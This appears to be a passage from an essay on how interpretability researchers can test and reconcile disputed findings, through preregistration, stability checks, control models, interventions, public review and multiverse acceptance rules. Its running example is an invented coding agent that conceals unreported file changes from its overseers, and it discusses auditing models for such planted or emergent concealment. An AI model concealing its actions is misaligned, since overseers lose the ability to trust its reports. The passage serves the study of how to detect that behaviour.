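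The 0% result does not show that the coset explanation is false. The explanation doesn't specify which numbers a neuron assigns to the cosets, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for whatever was unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also had to choose how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they had a rival explanation of their own.

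The dispute was only partly settled. The matrix and coset descriptions of single neurons are compatible, and about half of the networks now have an explanation with a strong guarantee. The other half also show both patterns, so the patterns alone don't explain how a network gets its answers. We also can't use this dispute to estimate how often interpretability teams disagree, because Stander and colleagues had read the earlier explanation before they published theirs, and a second team that merely confirmed the first might have attracted much less attention.

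### Whether a frontier model would allow the same resolution

The auditors could agree because the training data contained documents that gave the answer. The permutation researchers had no such documents, but they knew the correct output for every input and could use well-developed mathematics to describe what the network might be doing. This let a third team look for structure the others had missed and measure how much of the network's behaviour each explanation could guarantee.

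A developer investigating its own frontier model has the weights and the training data, as the three successful teams did. But Marks and colleagues expect that real objectives would emerge from many parts of training and might never be stated in any document. An auditor could then search all the data without finding anything that confirms her interpretation. If an outside auditor had only API access, as team 4 did, her failure to confirm a developer's finding would be weak evidence that the finding was wrong.

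Trying every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. A proof could in principle cover them all without testing each one, as it did for the triangle, but it would need an exact statement of what the model should do. For permutations, that statement is "output x⋆y", but nobody has an equally exact definition of concealment.

If two teams disagreed about how to label a concealment feature in Mythos Preview, they could run more experiments, but they would have no planted document or complete list of correct outputs to check their labels against.

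## Ways to test a finding before relying on it

Two teams that disagree about a concealment feature in a frontier model have no known answer to check their findings against. They can still test how much those findings depend on their own choices, and whether any evidence supports one team's finding over the other's. The procedures in the table address different causes of disagreement.

| Procedure | What the analyst puts in | What she gets out | What it can remove |
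|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A question, a plan and a pass mark, before she sees the results | A pass, a fail or an unclear result | Vague questions and choices made to fit the data |
| Stability check | Several runs that differ in one factor | A measure of how far the scores agree | Findings that rest on noisy scores |
| Control models | The same analysis of models that lack the mechanism | The results to expect when nothing is there | False positives |
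| Interventions and new cases | Predictions on which rival explanations differ | Hits and misses | Some non-identifiability |
| Public review | Criticisms and replications | A record that others can correct | Mistakes |
| Multiverse with an acceptance rule | A list of defensible specifications | The share that supports each claim | Claims that depend on one specification |

### Registering the plan

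Interpretability researchers can preregister their analyses, as some psychologists do. The plan should state which results would count against the claim, and the analyst has to deposit it where she can't quietly change it. In the invented dispute over the coding agent, each team would have had to define concealment, say which features counted and set a threshold before opening the 1,000 transcripts. Neither team could then choose a feature because it happened to be active. If both teams registered the same question, they also couldn't disagree just because they had interpreted the question differently.

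AI research venues do not require registration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance. It adds that researchers in other fields recommend the practice even though it can cause stress and lengthen projects.

Some interpretability researchers register their plans anyway. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of a geometric property of autoencoder features in Google's Gemma, the result was the opposite of the registered prediction. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis by when the researchers fixed its rules. In one registered test, they found an improvement of 6.4 percentage points, but their plan required 8.25, so they reported the result as unclear. Without the plan, they could easily have presented 6.4 points as a success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that, in general, a researcher who misses a numerical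 threshold set in advance can't silently replace her claim with a weaker one.

Registration can also commit a researcher to a poor measure. Mahale predicted that statements about circuits would disagree over 10 percentage points more often than the circuits' behaviour. The registered measure gave a gap of 33 points. But among circuits of equal size, the gap was under 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the behaviour disagreed more often than the statements. Mahale reported both results, which is probably the best a researcher can do after discovering such a problem.

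A developer often learns what to look for only after an incident, when analysts have already read the transcripts. The analysts can still register a plan for analyzing new transcripts, or give the plan to an outsider if the model is secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. Developers could report the same information for interpretability findings.

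### Stability checks and reporting checklists

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check on scores for feature labels. The analyst repeats the scoring several times, varying one factor, by default the random draw of passages. The scores pass if their intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

These thresholds are lenient. At an ICC of 0.5, two auditors who each keep the features above the median would disagree on a third of the features. Two random top-ten lists from a pool of 250 features share 0.4 features on average, so two lists with a single feature in common would pass the second test. Yet none of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied reached an ICC of 0.5 when only the draw changed. The researchers call passing a minimum condition because a consistent score can still measure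 the wrong thing.

They also propose a reporting checklist that covers the text collection, the number of passages and how the analyst selected them, the number of draws, the labelling model's version and at least one measure of stability. A checklist helps readers see where two studies differed, though it does not remove any disagreement. This one omits the scoring model, which the researchers held fixed in their experiments, although they acknowledge that it can affect scores.

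Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a researcher who says a component causes a behaviour should list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions were false. For a circuit, one assumption is that switching off a component does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. A high faithfulness score does not show that this assumption holds.

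Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in ten well-known papers, although six discussed them in part. They report the same for 30 more papers, but that evidence is much weaker because the two coders worked from titles and abstracts. The coders also agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of those 30 papers. A checklist can therefore create new disagreements if its items are vague.

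### Controls on random and altered models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many places at once. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend similar tests for language models, in which an analyst applies her whole procedure to a system that can't contain the mechanism she is looking for and checks whether she still finds it. Méloux and colleagues trained a probe on a language model with random weights, and the probe could predict to some extent whether a film review was positive.

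The analyst can turn this into a significance test. If she runs B control models and m of them score at least as high as the real model, then

p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 controls matches the real model, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two match it, p is 0.14. Many controls need no retraining, so the test can take little compute even for large models.

The choice of control determines what the test can show. A finding should easily score higher on a trained network than on one with random weights, but Heap and colleagues found that label scores sometimes don't. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned. For a concealment feature, an auditor might prefer a checkpoint from before post-training. If the same procedure finds an equally active feature in that checkpoint on the same transcripts, the feature probably responds to the text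 and did not come from post-training.

Controls can't resolve non-identifiability. The XOR network had two perfect explanations, and both would outperform a random-network control. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two causes and suggest a different remedy for each. If the method is so flexible that many explanations fit, the analyst should restrict the kinds of explanation she allows. If the model has several mechanisms that each suffice, she needs a wider range of interventions. Running fewer tests can't help, because every explanation that fitted before will still fit.

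They exempt exploratory work from these requirements, since its purpose is to produce hypotheses. An analyst looking through features for ideas doesn't need 20 control models until she wants someone to rely on what she found.

### Interventions and new cases

The right test depends on the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a feature might predict a text's sentiment, help an analyst steer the sentiment of the model's output, or play a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment. Showing that a feature does one of these things doesn't show that it does the others.

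Interventions can also help analysts choose between specifications. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied regression probes trained with different penalties on large weights. With no penalty, a probe relies too much on directions in which the activations hardly vary and which correlate with the property by accident. In a small transformer and in Llama-2-7B, interventions based on the probes worked better as the penalty increased, up to a point, and then worse. A team that checked only how well its probe read the property might have defended several penalty settings, but the interventions gave a reason to prefer one.

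Interventions can produce both false positives and false negatives. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing either the expected direction or one at right angles to it produced the expected behaviour. A false negative can occur when an analyst removes a component that matters but other components compensate, so the output hardly changes. Seeing no effect after suppressing a concealment feature therefore does not prove that the feature is irrelevant.

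Testing predictions on new cases protects against labels that fit only the examples they came from. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, locked some of its test data with code that opened it only if the registered plan was in place and unmodified. Each test set was opened once. A set that the analyst has already seen can't provide the same protection again, so an audit of rare behaviour may quickly use up its few good examples.

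New cases don't help if they share the old ones' flaw, for instance if every new transcript with concealment also contains an edit to version-control history. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders and probes only "maybe" meet the standard of predicting what a model will do.

### Continuous public review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review before publication is not enough. It cites the dispute over permutation networks, in which both teams' papers had passed peer review. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers can post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication or a doubt about one plot. Each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the platform would warn people following the claim.

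Researchers would also debate guidelines on the platform and could revise them at any time. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace the links between claims and rerun code, much as AI analysts already cheaply reanalyze ordinary datasets.

In an invented medical study, researchers claim that certain components help a model label descriptions of heart attack symptoms as "urgent". Auditors check the data and the corrupted prompts and reproduce the main results, but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent". Restoring a component could raise that probability from 10% to 20% while raising the probability of "non-urgent" from 10% to 30%, as other words become less likely. The component would help by the researchers' measure, even though the model would now prefer the wrong label. When the auditors instead measure the logit difference between the two labels,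 the central claim fails.

In this case, review showed that a choice that had looked defensible was a mistake. Review helps less when both options remain defensible, and it depends on people choosing to take part. Lan and colleagues had no users yet. Reviewers may also concentrate on famous claims, and outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a model whose weights are secret. Lan and colleagues answer the objection that standards are premature by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and easy to change.

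### Mahale's acceptance rule

After all these tests, an analyst may still have many defensible specifications. A multiverse analysis shows how much the conclusion varies between them, but not how much variation is acceptable.

Mahale proposes a rule for circuit claims that providers of high-risk AI systems might include in their technical documentation. The provider cites a source for every option and publishes a fixed program that turns each result into a claim. If π* is the modal share, the provider may file the most common claim only if

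π* ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerance. Mahale considered tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which require agreement of 95%, 90% and 80%. The provider also has to report the flip rate and how many specifications gave no result under each option.

The circuits from GPT-2 small had a modal share of 41.1% and failed at every tolerance. Even the simplest version of the claim, with two possible statements, reached 72.9%.

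A claim can pass even when there is still considerable disagreement. If 80% of a large set of specifications lead to one answer and 20% lead to another, two chosen at random will differ 32% of the time. A provider can also pass by making a vague claim, such as "the behaviour involves several layers", which may fit every circuit.

Even a unanimous result may contain no information about the model. In Mahale's data, a provider who declared only settings that produce very large circuits would pass with 100% agreement, but so would random selections of edges. The rule therefore needs the kind of control Méloux and colleagues recommend.

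### How near-copies change the result

Suppose teams A and B agree on 100 analysis specifications for the coding agent. Seventy indicate that a concealment feature is present, and 30 indicate that it is absent. At α = 0.20, the claim that the feature is present fails because it needs support from at least 80 specifications.

Someone then adds 60 near-copies of one agreeing specification, each with a slightly different activity threshold and each as defensible as the original. Now 130 of 160 specifications agree, or 81%, and the claim passes although nobody has learned anything new about the agent. Adding 50 copies would have been enough, as would removing 13 of the 30 disagreeing specifications, since 70 of 87 is just over 80%.

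Combining every option with every other prevents the first trick, because adding a trivial new threshold then also duplicates the specifications with contrary results. But some options make sense only with certain others. In Mahale's grid, five of the seven replacement methods use corrupted prompts, which come in four types, so each of the five counted four times as much as either of the other two. Failed searches shifted the weights further. Specifications that used the comprehensiveness metric were a quarter of those planned but 52% of those that produced a circuit.

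*Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a cell biology study, measures how much the composition of the set of models can matter. The researchers counted the cells for which acceptable models gave conflicting predictions about what the cell would become. The models conflicted on 3.8% of cells when the set contained 24 variants of one algorithm, and on 17.3% when the 24 variants came from two algorithms. Across sets of eight, the share ranged from 0.7% to 20.3%, so two analysts who each ran eight models could have reported very different amounts of disagreement.

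Unequal weights could correct for near-copies, but the wrong weights would make the problem worse. Comet Toolbox's *Multiverse integration*, the documentation for a software package, describes one method that gives more weight to a specification if its estimate barely changes when the analyst changes one decision. That method would give near-copies a lot of weight. Giving equal weight to each family of similar specifications would be better here, although someone would have to decide which specifications belong to the same family.

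### Who decides what is defensible

Mahale considers it an advantage that a regulator does not have to judge which analytic choice is correct. But under this rule the provider still has to judge which choices belong in the set, and the provider has an interest in the outcome. A developer who wants to report that its model has no concealment feature can add near-copies to the set as easily as an auditor who wants to report that it does.

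Requiring a citation for every option gives only limited protection. Some published methods later proved unsound, and a better method may be too new to have a citation. A single unsound option can spoil a large part of the grid, as Del Giudice and Gangestad warned.

The provider could reduce the problem by publishing the list before running anything and letting critics propose additions and removals, with reasons. She would then report the modal share under her list and under theirs. If the claim passes under both, the dispute about the list doesn't affect the result. If it passes only under hers, readers know to examine the options on which the lists differ.

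### Why specifications are not votes

Counting how many specifications support a finding can mislead, because the correct specification may be in the minority and the number of ways to run a method isn't evidence for the method. On first-letter tasks, where researchers know the right answer, Matryoshka autoencoders had about a tenth of the absorption rate of a standard type. An analyst who ran nine standard autoencoders for every Matryoshka one could reject an accurate description of a general feature because most of the autoencoders miss part of that feature.

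A defender of the acceptance rule can reply that it measures whether a second competent analyst would probably file the same claim, which readers of an audit have good reason to want to know. The rule does not measure whether the claim is true. If a minority method is better, its supporters should be able to show this, and the inferior methods would then no longer be defensible.

Suppose the teams plant concealment in one copy of the agent and confirm that another copy has none. Of the 30 dissenting specifications, 20 miss the planted concealment, and of the 70 agreeing ones, 10 indicate concealment in the clean copy. The teams remove all 30 that failed this test with a known answer, whichever side they were on. Of the remaining 70, 60 indicate concealment in the original agent, so the modal share is 86%. The claim now passes at α = 0.20 but still fails at 0.10.

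The reply is convincing only where such tests exist. Concealment that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than concealment that emerges in ordinary training, and AuditBench showed that success in finding a behaviour depends heavily on how researchers instil it. Without a good test, a high modal share shows only that the analysts' methods agree, and they might agree because they share a flaw. It seems better to report the share and the reasons for dissent than to reduce them to a pass or a fail.

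### False alarms and missed warnings

A rule that demands wide agreement makes false alarms rarer and missed warnings more common. In the original case, the claim that a concealment feature was present failed even though 70 of 100 specifications supported it. Only 30 supported the claim that the feature was absent. Reporting only the first claim's failure could lead a reader to think there was no evidence of concealment. An auditor should apply the rule to both claims and report that the matter is unresolved when neither passes.

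Even then, the rule favours negative findings about rare features. If a concealment feature is real but only one specification in ten can find it, the false claim that it is absent has a modal share of 90% and passes at α = 0.10. The wrong layer, a small dictionary, an unlucky seed or a high threshold can each make a specification miss a feature. Failed searches raise a similar problem. In Mahale's study, "no circuit found" would have been the most common result if it had counted as a conclusion.

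How much agreement to demand should depend on what each error costs. Say that an unnecessary pause in deployment costs 10 units and a missed warning costs 90. If p is the probability that the model really conceals its actions, a pause is worthwhile when

90p > 10(1 − p)

which means when p is above 10%. Further study needs even less. If it costs 1 unit and would uncover a real problem half the time, it is worthwhile when 0.5 × 90p > 1, or when p is above about 2%. These costs are invented, and p is not the share of specifications that report concealment. An auditor has to estimate it from everything she knows, including how common such behaviour is and how often each specification raises a false alarm.

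Not every weak signal should lead to further study. When the behaviour is rare, most alarms are false, and reviewers who spend their time on those will miss real cases. But the concealment finding in the constructed case comes from a few dozen transcripts that already contain unreported changes to files. A developer could reasonably read more transcripts and suppress the feature in a test copy, even though support from 70 of 100 specifications would not justify stating in a system card that the model conceals what it does.
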